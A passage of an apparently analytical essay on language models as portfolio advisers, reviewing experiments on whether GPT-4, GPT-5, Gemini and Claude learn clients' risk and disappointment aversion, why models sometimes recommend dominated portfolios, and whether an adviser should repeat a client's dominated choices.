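For risk aversion, the slope was 0.002 with one past choice and 0.468 with 175. With 175 choices, two clients whose true ρ differed by 0.30 would get recommendations whose recovered ρ differed by about 0.14 on average. The slope was significantly above zero with as few as ten choices, and much of the improvement came from fairly short histories. Noise in the clients' choices cannot explain why the slope stayed well below 1, because the simulated clients made no errors.

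GPT-4 barely learned disappointment aversion. The slope for β was slightly above zero when the model was shown 10 or 175 choices, but it never differed significantly from the slope with one choice. In a separate comparison with the real choices of 323 people with moderate preferences, GPT-4 again learned something about risk aversion but little about disappointment aversion. GPT-3.5 Turbo personalised its recommendations less well and less stably than GPT-4.

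When GPT-4 was shown only one of a client's past choices, it seems to have kept to its default advice. The median ρ of its recommendations was 0.693, compared with 0.690 when it had no client data.

In the study, GPT-4's recommendations were moderately risk-averse without client data, and they varied with the client's risk aversion when it was shown enough of the client's past choices. Matthew Kovach, one of the researchers, overstated these results in Purdue University's *Economics professor finds LLMs promising but premature* (March 2024), saying that ChatGPT was much more consistent than people but prioritised expected value and did not consider the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

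### The Simulate-Recommend-Evaluate design

The 2026 version uses only simulated clients and covers a much wider range of preferences. Kim and colleagues call the procedure Simulate-Recommend-Evaluate. They intend it for any decision where researchers can specify preferences and calculate the best choice, such as how much to save over time or how to share money with others.

In the first stage, the researchers pick β from a grid between −0.9 and 0.9 and ρ from a grid between 0.2 and 0.95, then calculate the client's best purchases using Gul's formula. The budget is always 100, and the two prices are random numbers from 1 to 10, at least one of which must be 5 or more. The better payoff gets 91% of the weight when β is −0.9 and 34% when β is 0.9. Most real people fall in the disappointment-averse half of the grid, where β is positive.

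In the second stage, the researchers show a language model 0, 1, 5, 25 or 125 of the client's purchases and ask it to recommend purchases for 25 new budgets. The prompt includes past prices and purchases but not the formula or the client's β and ρ. The researchers repeat each request 30 times in separate conversations because a model's answers vary. The prompt gives prices directly, whereas the 2024 version gave returns per point. Earlier GPT models, but not GPT-5, had trouble staying within the budget under the original wording.

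In the third stage, the researchers compare each recommendation y with the client's best purchase x. They average three measures over the 25 budgets, and for each of them 0 is a perfect score:

- Distance: ‖y − x‖ / ‖x‖, the straight-line distance between the two portfolios relative to the size of the best one.
- Difference in risk-taking: the gap between the cheaper asset's share of the units in y and in x, divided by its share in x.
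- Welfare loss: |U(x) − U(y)| / |U(x)|, the share of utility that the client would lose by following the advice.

Suppose A costs 2, B costs 5, and the client's β and ρ are both 0.5. The best purchase is 26.3 units of A and 9.5 of B. A model that picks up the client's risk aversion but misses the disappointment aversion would recommend 35.7 units of A and 5.7 of B. The distance is 0.36 and the difference in risk-taking is 0.17, but the welfare loss is only 0.026. A recommended portfolio can therefore be quite far from the best one and still reduce the client's welfare only slightly.

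A weakness of the welfare measure is that it depends on where utility is set to zero, which is arbitrary. Leaving out the "−1" in the power utility formula would change none of the client's choices, but it would reduce the loss in this example from 2.6% to 1.9%. The measure is reliable for ranking recommendations to the same client but less so for comparing clients with different preferences.

### Separating risk aversion from disappointment aversion

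The researchers also estimate which β and ρ would best explain a model's recommendations, as they did in 2024. This is possible because the two parameters affect purchases differently. When a client with Gul's preferences buys unequal amounts of the two assets,

ln(units of cheaper asset / units of dearer asset) = [ln(dearer price / cheaper price) − ln(1 + β)] / ρ.

A higher ρ makes purchases respond less to any change in relative prices. A higher β subtracts a larger fixed amount from the price gap before the client responds to it. If β is positive and the right-hand side is zero or less, the client buys equal amounts.

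Two purchases can be enough to find both ρ and β. If the client above buys 26.3 and 9.5 units at prices of 2 and 5, and 32 and 4.5 units at prices of 2 and 8, the log of the quantity ratio rises from 1.02 to 1.96. The log of the price ratio rises by half as much, 0.47, so ρ is 0.5. Substituting that into the formula for either purchase gives a β of 0.5. An analyst who knew the formula could therefore work out most clients' preferences from very short histories, provided that the purchases contained no errors, but the models had to find the pattern without it.

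The most distinctive sign of disappointment aversion is that the client buys equal amounts at slightly different prices, but this can be rare. A client with the human median β of 0.121 does this only when the prices are within 12.1% of each other, which happens in about one round in eight given how the researchers drew the prices. A history of five choices will often contain no such round, while a history of 125 will contain about 16.

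For strong elation seekers, β can be almost impossible to estimate. A client with a β of −0.9 and a ρ of 0.2 buys at least 100,000 units of the cheaper asset for each unit of the dearer one. With a β of −0.8, the figure is at least 3,125. Both clients spend almost all their money on the cheaper asset, so their histories look the same. Poor estimates of β in this part of the grid are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the advice.

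### Results for GPT-5, Gemini and Claude

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the latest versions when they collected the data. Recommendations generally improved with longer histories, but the amount of improvement varied widely across the grid.

Like GPT-4, GPT-5 learned risk aversion better than disappointment aversion. Gemini learned mainly from clients with strong disappointment aversion and much less from elation seekers. Claude learned across the widest range of preferences. The researchers state more broadly that language models systematically fail to learn disappointment aversion, which fits their results for GPT-5 but not for Claude, or for Gemini with strongly disappointment-averse clients.

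Gemini may have done well with strongly disappointment-averse clients partly because their choices follow a visible pattern. A client with a β of 0.9 buys equal amounts of both assets unless one price is at least 1.9 times the other. At the prices in the experiment, such a client buys equal amounts in more than half of the rounds.

For comparison, the researchers trained three standard machine-learning methods on each client's history. Nearest neighbours finds the past rounds with the most similar prices and averages what the client bought in them. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees that each group past rounds by price. Support vector regression fits a smooth curve to past purchases and ignores small errors. None of the three has built-in information about money, risk or advice.

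All three improved almost everywhere on the grid. Kim and colleagues measured improvement as the error with 125 past choices divided by the error with five, so a lower ratio means more improvement. For welfare loss, most of the random forest's ratios were below 0.1 and many of those for support vector regression were below 0.05, so the 120 extra choices often removed over 90% or 95% of the loss. The language models improved much less consistently.

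The methods were less reliable at recovering β and ρ. The random forest estimated β poorly when its true value was between 0 and 0.3, a range that includes the human median. For clients with a β of −0.9 and a low ρ, support vector regression's error in estimating β grew up to 11-fold as the number of choices rose from five to 125. Yet the same method's welfare loss fell across the whole grid, as one would expect if β hardly affects these clients' purchases.

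A low ratio shows that a method improved a lot, but its advice may still be worse than that of a method with a higher ratio. A method whose welfare loss falls from 20% to 2% has a ratio of 0.1. One whose loss falls from 3% to 1.5% has a ratio of 0.5 but gives better advice at both history lengths. A language model may also have little room to improve because its default is already sensible. GPT-5's default of putting everything on the cheaper asset, for example, is nearly ideal for a strong elation seeker. The ratios do show that the histories contained a usable pattern, since simple methods found it.

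### How one past choice misled GPT-5

GPT-5 made its most striking mistake when it was shown one past choice by a client with a ρ of 0.2. A had been the cheaper asset in that round, and the client had bought almost nothing else. GPT-5 then made dominated recommendations over a wide range of new prices, putting nearly the whole budget into A even though A was now the more expensive asset.

A single choice of this kind fits at least two rules: "buy mostly A" and "buy mostly the cheaper asset". The rules give the same answer while A is cheaper and opposite answers once B is cheaper. The table shows this for a client with ρ = 0.2 and β = 0, using example prices. This client spent 97.5% of the budget on A in the past round, so each rule puts 97.5% into the asset it selects.

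| Prices of A and B | Client's best purchase | 97.5% on A | 97.5% on the cheaper asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 (past round) | 48.8 and 0.5 | 48.8 and 0.5 | 48.8 and 0.5 |
| 5 and 2 | 0.5 and 48.8 | 19.5 and 1.25 | 0.5 and 48.8 |
| 4 and 5 | 17.7 and 5.8 | 24.4 and 0.5 | 24.4 and 0.5 |

In the second row, buying 1.25 of A and 19.5 of B gives the client the same lottery as buying 19.5 of A and 1.25 of B, but costs only 45% as much. The best purchase is worth about $21 in cash to the client, and the "mostly A" purchase is worth about $9.

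The past choice is consistent with "mostly A", but only about 2.5% of Choi and colleagues' participants chose that way. The two states were equally likely, so the client had no obvious reason to favour A except its price. An adviser who knew nothing else about the client should have considered "mostly the cheaper asset" much more likely.

For this client, GPT-5 gave worse advice after seeing one past choice than it gave with no client data. At prices of 5 and 2, its default recommendation of 50 units of B is worth about $21 to the client, almost as much as the best purchase.

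This mistake differs from GPT-4's dominated recommendations to subject 3237002, because the simulated client's history contained no dominated choice.

### What longer histories add

Five past choices are usually enough to tell the two rules apart. "Mostly A" no longer fits once the history includes a round in which B was cheaper and the client bought mostly B. Each asset is equally likely to be the cheaper one in any round, so the chance that the same asset is cheaper in all five is one in 16. With 25 choices, it is less than one in 16 million.

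The improvement ratios start from five choices, so they leave out most of this correction and mainly measure what a model learns afterwards, which is how strongly the client responds to price. In the last row of the table, where the prices are 4 and 5, the client spends only 71% of the budget on the cheaper asset, so "mostly the cheaper asset" is also wrong as a general description. A model can learn the correct rule only from rounds with both large and small price gaps, and longer histories contain more of each.

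Research on other kinds of choice has also found that models make limited use of longer histories. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend one of three flights to a simulated traveller. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and cost. After each of five rounds, the researchers told the model which flight the traveller preferred and tested it on 100 new sets of flights. They compared the models with people and with a Bayesian assistant, a program that starts with 624 possible sets of preferences and updates the probability of each after every choice.

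| | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Guessing would be correct 33% of the time. Most of the models improved little after the first round, and extending the task to 30 rounds did not help much. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) observe that models often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option, and this may be one reason. The models in the table are older than those in Kim and colleagues' 2026 experiments, so the table is a poor guide to how current models would do.

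The models could nonetheless learn the skill. Qiu and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 9B to imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and Gemma's accuracy after five rounds rose from 37% to 76%. Training it on the traveller's actual preferred flights raised accuracy only to 61%. Unlike a list of correct answers, the Bayesian assistant's early guesses reflect how little one or two choices reveal.

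Longer histories do help models predict real people's choices. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) compares showing a model a customer's own past choices with showing it the same set of examples for every customer. Predictions improved with more examples in both cases, but they were consistently better with the customer's own choices, so the improvement did not come only from seeing more examples of the task.

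There may be better ways to use the history than putting it in the prompt. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses a language model only for an initial estimate of a person's preferences, then updates that estimate with a statistical formula after each choice. This method was never significantly worse than showing the model the same choices directly. On four datasets, including choices between cars and between beers, its advantage grew as the choices accumulated, reaching up to 17 percentage points.

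## Is the model maximising a fitted utility function or copying a pattern?

A model can fit a utility function to a client's past purchases and recommend whatever maximises that function at the new prices, or it can recommend portfolios that resemble the past ones. In the 2024 version of their study, Kim and colleagues reported that GPT-4's recommendations were highly consistent with expected-utility maximisation and followed clients' risk aversion, though not their disappointment aversion, which suggests that the model was at least partly fitting a utility function. In the 2026 version, they wrote that GPT-5 seems to impose no normative constraints and instead "imitates the local pattern in the data it receives".

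Maximising a fitted utility function and copying a client's choices often lead to the same advice, because a client who maximises a utility function makes choices that are good to copy. Dominated recommendations help to tell the two apart, because a model that maximises any of a large class of utility functions never makes one.

### What Gul's formula rules out

Suppose a model has fitted Gul's formula to a client's history, with some β above −1. Asset A now costs more than asset B, and the model is about to recommend x units of A and y units of B, where x is larger than y. If the prices are p_A and p_B, swapping the two quantities would save

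(p_A x + p_B y) − (p_A y + p_B x) = (p_A − p_B) × (x − y).

Both brackets are positive, so the swapped portfolio costs less than the original. Utility in Gul's formula doesn't depend on which asset pays which amount, so the swap leaves it unchanged. The formula also puts positive weight on both payoffs, so spending the savings raises utility. The original portfolio therefore cannot have been the best one.

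This holds for every β and ρ the model might have inferred, so poor estimates of the client's preferences cannot explain a dominated recommendation. In one case where GPT-5 saw a single past choice, A had cost 1.94 and B 6.77, and the client had bought 51.2 units of A and 0.06 of B. Many pairs of β and ρ fit that purchase exactly. They all give similar advice once the prices change to 5 for A and 2 for B:

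| β | ρ that fits the purchase | Units of B to buy for each unit of A |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.29 | about 270 |
| −0.1 (the client's true value) | 0.20 | about 165 |
| 0 | 0.18 | about 145 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | about 60 |

GPT-5 still recommended mostly A even when A was much more expensive, so it cannot have been maximising any version of Gul's formula, including ordinary expected utility with the correct odds.

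### Utility functions that favour one asset by name

The proof assumes that the assets' names don't matter. Without that assumption, a utility function can produce the same advice. The client in the example spent 99.6% of the budget on A, and someone maximising x_A^0.996 × x_B^0.004 would spend that share at any prices. GPT-5 may have copied the client's budget shares, or it may have inferred that the client cares far more about money in the state where A pays out. Both rules give the same recommendation for every new budget, so more budgets of the same kind could not show which one GPT-5 used.

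Longer histories make the two explanations easier to distinguish. GPT-4 recommended about 33 units of A and 15 of B to Subject 3237002, although A cost 65% more. This recommendation could maximise a risk-averse expected-utility function only if the function weighted a payoff in A's state at least 1.65 times as heavily as one in B's. If GPT-4 were maximising that function, it would also recommend more of A in every other round where A cost up to 65% more than B. If it recommended more of B in any of those rounds, it was not maximising that function.

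A model that copies past choices can make a dominated recommendation even when the client never made a mistake. Suppose a client with β = 0 and ρ = 0.2 once faced prices of 5 for A and 6 for B, and bought 13.5 units of A and 5.4 of B. The prices are now 6 and 5.5, and that earlier round is the most similar one to copy. A model that copies the purchase of A and spends the rest of the budget on B recommends 13.5 units of A and 3.5 of B. This is dominated because it includes more of A than B, although B is now cheaper. The client would have bought 6.9 units of A and 10.7 of B. With more past rounds to copy from, such mistakes should become rarer and occur mostly where the prices are nearly equal.

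A model's recommendations can also be tested for consistency. A model that maximises one fixed, increasing function across all 25 new problems has a CCEI of 1, even if the function favours A. One in 20 of GPT-4's recommendation sets for real clients scored 0.778 or lower. Random variation in GPT-4's output probably does not fully explain these low scores, because 95% of the sets without client data scored at least 0.999. For the clients with low scores, GPT-4 was probably not maximising any single utility function.

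### Why recovered preferences do not settle the question

Accurate estimates of β and ρ from a model's recommendations do not show that the model has fitted a utility function. Kim and colleagues suggest using these estimates to distinguish surface imitation from real learning of preferences, but their own comparison with machine-learning methods undermines this. Nearest neighbours only copies the client, averaging past purchases at similar prices, yet its estimated β and ρ moved closer to the true values across most of the grid as the history grew.

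The estimates can also mislead in the other direction. In one sample, GPT-5 was shown five choices that a client with a β of −0.1 and a ρ of 0.2 had made. It stopped making dominated recommendations and put almost everything on one asset or the other, as the client would have done. The best-fitting formula roughly matched these recommendations, but its β was positive, which wrongly implied that the client was disappointment-averse.

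Some of GPT-5's advice looks like neither fitting nor copying. For a client with a β of 0.1 and a ρ of 0.2, its recommendations after 25 past choices resembled a mirror image of the best purchases. Exactly mirroring a best purchase with unequal amounts of the two assets means buying more of the more expensive one, so many of these recommendations were probably dominated. GPT-5 may have confused the two assets' columns in the table.

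After 125 choices by the same client, GPT-5 recommended roughly equal amounts of A and B at all prices. Such a recommendation is never dominated, but it is poor advice for someone who would buy about 60 units of A for each unit of B when A costs 2 and B costs 5. GPT-5 may have copied the client's average. Each asset is the cheaper one in about half the rounds, so a client who always buys mostly the cheaper asset holds about half A on average.

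GPT-5's advice looked more like the result of fitting a utility function when the client had a β of 0.1 and a ρ of 0.45, which is close to the human median. After five choices, its recommendations were on average less than 5% away from the best purchases. As the history grew, the estimated ρ moved towards the true value but the estimated β stayed at zero, as would happen if the model fitted an expected-utility function and never considered disappointment aversion. GPT-5 may therefore use different methods for different clients.

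### When a fitted function recommends dominated options

A model that gives dominated advice could still be maximising a fitted utility function, even one that ignores names, if the function does not always increase with money. Some common ones do not. The quadratic function u(x) = x − βx² that Buchanan and Foster fitted to their models peaks at 1/(2β), which for Ministral 3 (β = 0.0114) is a return of about 44%. A certain return of 44% has a utility of 21.9 and a certain return of 60% has a utility of 19.0, so maximising this function means choosing the lower return.

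Their own menus could not expose this flaw, because the mean returns went no higher than 18%. At a given standard deviation, the function always ranks a higher mean first in that range. The problem appears when the menu lists the possible returns:

| Lottery | Mean | Standard deviation | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of +60% or −30% | 15% | 45% | −10.7 |
| Even chance of +44% or −30% | 7% | 37% | −9.2 |

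The first lottery dominates the second, but the fitted function gives the second a higher value, so a model that followed the function exactly would choose the second. The means and standard deviations of both lotteries are within the range that Buchanan and Foster used.

Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose according to quadratic utility functions with a β of 0.0001 or 0.0045, and its choices closely matched the targets. A language model can therefore learn to act on a specified utility function, at least on menus like those in its training. With a β of 0.0045, utility falls as returns rise above 111%, so if developers built this function into an adviser that maximised it faithfully, the adviser could choose dominated options when higher returns are possible.

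But quadratic utility does not explain GPT-5's dominated advice. When the odds are even, a quadratic maximiser would buy more of the costlier asset only if both holdings were past the peak. That is impossible here because a budget of 100 cannot buy 44 units of both assets when at least one price is 5 or more.

### Accurate predictions of people include dominated choices

A model could also recommend dominated options because it predicts people well. Mullainathan and Rambachan developed a program that searches a predictive algorithm for choices that expected utility cannot explain. It starts from a random pair of lotteries, adjusts the payoffs and probabilities, and keeps the problems where no increasing utility function fits the algorithm's predictions.

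They first applied the procedure to simulated choosers who valued money linearly but distorted probabilities. Of the 309 anomalies it found, 83 were choices of a dominated lottery, and 81 of those came from one setting in which the decision weights could add up to less than one. For example, suppose each half of an even chance gets a weight of 0.42. An even chance of $9 or $10 is then worth only $7.98 to the chooser, who therefore prefers a guaranteed $8.50, even though the lottery pays at least $9.

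Researchers trained a small neural network on Choices13K, a public dataset of online workers' decisions. The network received only the payoffs, the probabilities and the share of people who chose each lottery. A program then searched the network's predictions for violations of expected utility theory. Dominated choices made up 753 of the 881 anomalies it found with two-payoff lotteries and 1,634 of the 1,982 with three-payoff lotteries. Because the program was looking for violations, these proportions do not show how often the network predicted a dominated choice. People's choices violated dominance in 14% of the dataset's problems, and the network learned to predict such violations without being given a theory of why they happen.

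A language model trained on human text could learn similar patterns. If it gave advice by predicting what the client would choose, it would recommend a dominated option whenever it predicted that the client would choose one.

The violations in Choices13K may be weak evidence of what people want. *A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) explains the same data as a mixture of 12 simple rules, such as comparing the most likely outcomes or the extreme ones, with weights that vary with the features of the problem. This model closes about 97% of the gap in prediction error between a neural version of expected utility and the best benchmark. Rules that represent inattention account for roughly half of the predicted choices, which suggests many online workers weren't comparing the lotteries carefully.

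Seror identifies the weights from problems in which the rules select different lotteries. If two rules always select the same lottery, people's choices can't reveal which one they are using. The same difficulty arises in telling whether a language model is maximising a fitted utility function or copying a pattern, so a useful test has to include problems where the two lead to different advice.

### Why choices cannot separate aims from errors

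Even a model that tried to fit the client's true preferences might be unable to identify them from the client's choices. A client who buys more of the more expensive asset may want extra money in the state where that asset pays out, or may have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this ambiguity is general in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. The agent's behaviour depends on its aims and on its planner, the procedure that turns those aims into choices, and both are unknown. If the planner may be irrational in unknown ways, many combinations of aims and planner explain the same behaviour.

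The same choices can fit very different combinations of preferences and ways of choosing. If a client's purchases always maximise Gul's formula, the purchases fit someone who likes money and chooses perfectly just as well as someone who dislikes money and always picks the portfolio they least want. A conference review of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* also notes that the inferred aims could be the exact opposite of the true ones.

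More data cannot resolve this, because both accounts predict the same purchase from every budget. Preferring the simpler account does not help enough either. It is very simple to assume that the client chooses perfectly and wants only to do whatever they do, but then every mistake counts as intended. A realistic account is more complicated because it has to describe the client's aims and biases separately. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions that observation alone cannot supply.

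The ambiguity is harmless for forecasting, since either set of preferences predicts the client's next purchase equally well. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the same paper, calls such sets "prediction-identical". But an adviser who acts on the wrong set could recommend the opposite of what the client wants.

Several assumptions would make the client's aims identifiable, at least in part, but they lead to different advice:

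- If the client never makes mistakes, every purchase reveals a preference. This is how Afriat's theorem builds a utility function from data, and under this assumption a client who keeps buying the dearer asset A must value money more in A's state.
- If more money is better and a dollar is worth the same in either state, a dominated purchase must be an error. Anyone who fits Gul's formula assumes this, because the formula cannot produce such a purchase.
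- If errors are random slips, consistent choices reveal preferences and occasional reversals reveal the error rate. Mullainathan and Rambachan estimated how often people would have to slip to explain their two-payoff anomalies other than dominance violations. The median rate was between 4.5% and 13.7%, depending on the kind of anomaly.

For a real client such as Subject 3237002, we cannot tell from the purchases alone whether GPT-4 copied errors or followed an unusual preference. Most people would call the purchases errors, because they assume that a dollar is worth the same whichever asset pays it. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem with their simulated clients, because they chose the clients' preferences and the clients never make mistakes.

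### Do models expect people to be rational?

Models seem to predict more rational choices than people actually make, which is some evidence against the idea that they simply reproduce human behaviour. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared a large dataset of human decisions with the predictions and simulations of several models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. The models' answers were closer to expected-value maximisation than people's choices were.

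The researchers also tested what models infer about a person from that person's decisions, and the models' inferences correlated strongly with people's. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' inferences reflect the common human expectation that others will act rationally, which is a poor guide to how people act.

An adviser that expects its client to be rational might dismiss a dominated purchase as a slip. But if the client repeatedly buys more of the pricier asset, the adviser may instead conclude that the client has a reason to want it, and so recommend more of it. Assuming rationality can therefore cause dominated recommendations, and Liu and colleagues' result does not show which response to expect.

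Newer evidence is mixed. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models generally decide in line with expected utility and may reproduce human irrationality poorly. *Sparks of Rationality* shows that instructions can move a reasoning model away from expected value. In one example, the model calculates from the expected values that it should gamble, then declines because the user wants it to show fear. It could still find the better option, but it was following an instruction to imitate a frightened person.

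### How prompt, history and model could change the method

Kim and colleagues' prompt is compatible with both fitting and copying. They tell the model to act as a recommendation system and find solutions "that the customer likes most". An online shop's recommendation system usually predicts what a customer will choose, so a forecast is a reasonable response. But they also tell the model that the past choices are there to help it understand the customer's preferences, which suggests fitting. They ask for numbers with no comments, so the model cannot point out that a past purchase looks like a mistake.

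Small changes to such a prompt could change the model's answer. Bini and colleagues found that telling models to make rational decisions reduced their biases. Asking for the best portfolio for the customer, and reminding the model that the two states are equally likely, might therefore reduce dominated recommendations. Asking what this customer would do next should instead encourage copying.

With a short history, a model has to rely on its own assumptions, as GPT-5's mistake after a single purchase shows. But a longer history can make copying more accurate as well as fitting, so a model's improvement with a longer history is not evidence that it is fitting a utility function.

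Models also differ in how they respond to a single past choice. GPT-4 apparently kept to its default advice, while GPT-5 followed the client's purchase. Differences in the prompts and simulated clients may explain part of this gap. The 2026 comparison of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude is fairer because all three did the same task. The models differed in skill, but Claude, which learned across the widest range of preferences, could have done so either by fitting a utility function or by copying a pattern well.

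### Experiments that would decide

The most direct test is to swap the assets' names in the new problems while leaving the history unchanged. The model would face each pair of prices in both orders, and the researchers would add A's share of the units in the two recommendations. A rule that ignores names gives a sum of 1. Spending 97.5% on A gives it a 94% share when A costs 5 and B costs 2, and a 99% share when the prices are reversed, so the sum is 1.93. Buchanan and Foster used a similar mirrored design to separate a model's preferences from its bias towards a label.

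In the published example, A was both the cheaper asset and the one listed first, so researchers should also repeat GPT-5's one-choice test with B as the cheaper asset in the history. Position bias may have added to the effect of the past choice, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 put everything on the cheaper asset when it had no client data.

Swapping the names cannot distinguish copying from maximising a utility function that gives extra weight to A's state. To separate the two, the prompt could state that the names are drawn at random in every round, so that A in one round is unrelated to A in the next. A model that had inferred a special interest in A's state would then have no reason to favour A, while a model that copied the numbers in A's column might still do so.

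Shuffling the past rounds would test a different kind of copying. Their order carries no information about a client with fixed preferences, so a fitted function should not depend on it. If the advice changes when different rounds come last, the model is probably overweighting recent examples. A stronger test would pair each purchase with the prices from another round, adjusting the quantities to keep the budget shares. This breaks the link between price and purchase, so a model that fits utility functions should find that none fits well. A model that copies average budget shares would give almost the same advice as before.

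To see how far an error spreads, researchers could replace a few purchases in a faultless simulated history with dominated ones, all in rounds where A costs about 2.5 times as much as B. A model maximising a utility function that depends only on payoffs would still never recommend a dominated portfolio. If the function gave A's state slightly more weight, the model would recommend dominated portfolios when A is only slightly more expensive than B. A model that copies similar rounds would recommend them mainly when A costs about 2.5 times as much.

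| Change to the experiment | Function of payoffs alone | Function with extra weight on A's state | Copying similar rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap names in the new problems | Follows the cheaper asset | Still leans towards A | May still lean towards A |
| Redraw names every round and say so | No change | Stops leaning towards A | May still lean towards A |
| Reorder the history | No change | No change | May follow the latest rounds |
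| Plant dominated choices at a large price gap | No dominated advice | Dominated advice at small price gaps | Dominated advice near the planted prices |

Finally, researchers could give the model the same history in two separate conversations, asking in one what the client will buy and in the other what the client should buy. For a simulated client who never makes mistakes, the two answers should be almost the same. For a client with planted mistakes, a good forecast would include some dominated purchases. If the advice included them just as often, the model would be treating a request for advice as a request for a prediction. If only the forecast included them, the model could predict the client's mistakes without recommending them, and the dominated advice in the original experiments might have come largely from the wording of the prompt.

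## Should an adviser repeat a client's dominated choices?

People do make dominated purchases, so a forecast that a client will make one can be correct. Recommending one is harder to defend. Some people would correct the client because they think the purchase is a mistake by the client's own standards, while others would defer to the client because they doubt that anyone else can know this.

Suppose a client has 100 to spend on assets A and B. Each unit of an asset pays $1 if that asset's state occurs, and the two states are equally likely. A costs 5 per unit, B costs 2, and the client buys 16 units of A and 10 of B. This gives an even chance of $16 or $10. Buying 10 units of A and 16 of B would give the same lottery for 82, and the remaining 18 would buy 9 more units of B. The client could therefore have had an even chance of $25 or $10.

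### The case for correction

The argument that this purchase is a mistake has four premises about the client:

1. The client cares only about the money that the portfolio pays.
2. The client prefers more money to less.
3. The client accepts that the two states are equally likely.
4. The client values a dollar equally in either state.

Someone who cares only about money, accepts the even odds and values a dollar equally in either state has no reason to prefer 16 of A and 10 of B to 10 of A and 16 of B. Adding 9 units of B to the second portfolio makes it better for anyone who prefers more money. The client therefore prefers an even chance of $25 or $10 to the purchase they made. The argument doesn't depend on the client's or the adviser's attitude to risk.

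A person who hires an adviser wants help pursuing their own aims, so the adviser should recommend what serves those aims rather than repeat choices that don't.

### Where the premises can fail

The assumption that a dollar is worth the same in either state is the easiest to challenge outside a laboratory. Suppose A pays out only if the client's employer shuts down, and B only if it stays open, in which case the client also earns $20. Including those earnings, the original purchase leaves the client with $16 or $30, while the supposedly better portfolio leaves $10 or $45, so neither dominates the other. A client with logarithmic utility would value the first at about $21.91 and the second at about $21.21, so the original purchase was sensible insurance. In the budget experiments, a random draw decides which asset pays, so a participant's other income does not depend on the result.

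A client might also distrust the stated odds. At these prices, a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would buy more of A than of B only if A's state had more than a 71% chance. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe how the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin deal with such cases by inferring a person's beliefs from their bets, comparing those beliefs with the actual frequencies, and working out what the person would have chosen with correct beliefs. This is reasonable for a coin toss or a computer's random draw, but when the asset is a share in a local business, the client may know more about the odds than the adviser.

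Preferring more money to less is hard to dispute, but this preference has exceptions. A payoff of $25 could be worse than one of $16 if it made the client ineligible for a means-tested benefit. A client may also care about more than money, and want to own A because a relative runs the company or because it builds wind farms.

An adviser has more reason to correct a dominated choice if it came from a misread instruction or random error. If the client confused the two price columns, the purchase is weak evidence of which portfolio the client wanted. But an adviser who deletes the dominated rounds and learns only from the others will misjudge the client. Suppose a client aims to hold equal amounts of both assets but misses at random, so that the cheaper asset makes up 40% of the units in half the rounds and 60% in the other half. Only the 40% rounds are dominated. After deleting them, the adviser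 sees a client who always holds 60% in the cheaper asset and seems willing to take some risk. It is better to keep every round and estimate how often and how badly the client errs.

Prices and quantities alone cannot rule out a hidden reason for the client's choice, which is the identification problem again. But unlike a researcher with an old dataset, an adviser can usually ask the client whether it matters which of the two assets pays. That question would uncover most of the exceptions above.

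### The case for deferring to choice

Economists have traditionally judged people's welfare by their choices. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) distinguish two justifications for this. The first is that choices reveal a person's true objectives. The second, which they adopt, is that choices are a guide to welfare "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". An adviser who takes the second view does not need to ask whether a client's purchase expressed their real aims.

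Because a person's choices can conflict, Bernheim and Rangel propose following them only where they are unambiguous. On their criterion, option x is better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They show that this relation never forms a cycle, and that no other criterion settles more comparisons without overruling some choice. Where choices conflict, the adviser has to accept the ambiguity.

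Under this criterion, an adviser cannot rank the better portfolio higher for the client above, because the client bought the dominated one when the better one was affordable. If the client never chose the better portfolio when the dominated one was available, the adviser would even have to rank the dominated one higher.

The answer depends largely on what counts as the same option. Bernheim and Rangel separate the things a person chooses between from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but that an evaluator ignores. They suggest testing whether the feature changes when someone else makes the decision. A car's colour is the same whoever picks the car, so it is part of the option, but the order in which a screen lists the options matters only to the person choosing, so it is an ancillary condition.

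By this test, a client who favours A because it comes first has conflicting preferences, since the same client would favour B if B came first. The criterion then supports neither portfolio. A client who cares more about money in A's state has no such conflict, so the criterion supports the purchase. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may disagree about which options count as the same, and they argue that their framework makes the source of the disagreement clear. Here, analysts could disagree about whether 16 of A with 10 of B is the same as 10 of A with 16 of B, and therefore about the premise that a dollar has the same value in either state.

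The framework also lets an analyst leave out "suspect" choices before applying the criterion. Infante and colleagues explain that these are choices made when something impaired a person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out a decision. If the client misread the prices, the adviser can set that purchase aside and rely on choices the client made with a clear view of the options. The adviser still defers to the client's choices but gives some more authority than others, and there is good reason to do so when the dominance was hidden. All 88 of Tversky and Kahneman's participants took the better marble lottery once they could compare the payoffs colour by colour.

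The way a company tests its product can also favour deference to clients. Kim and colleagues suggest that a firm could evaluate a language model by checking whether its recommendations are consistent with real clients' observed choices, even if those choices are noisy or systematically biased. The firm would not need to assume that the clients' behaviour fits any utility function. A model that reproduced a client's dominated purchases would score better on this test than one that corrected them.

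### Is there a rational self to consult?

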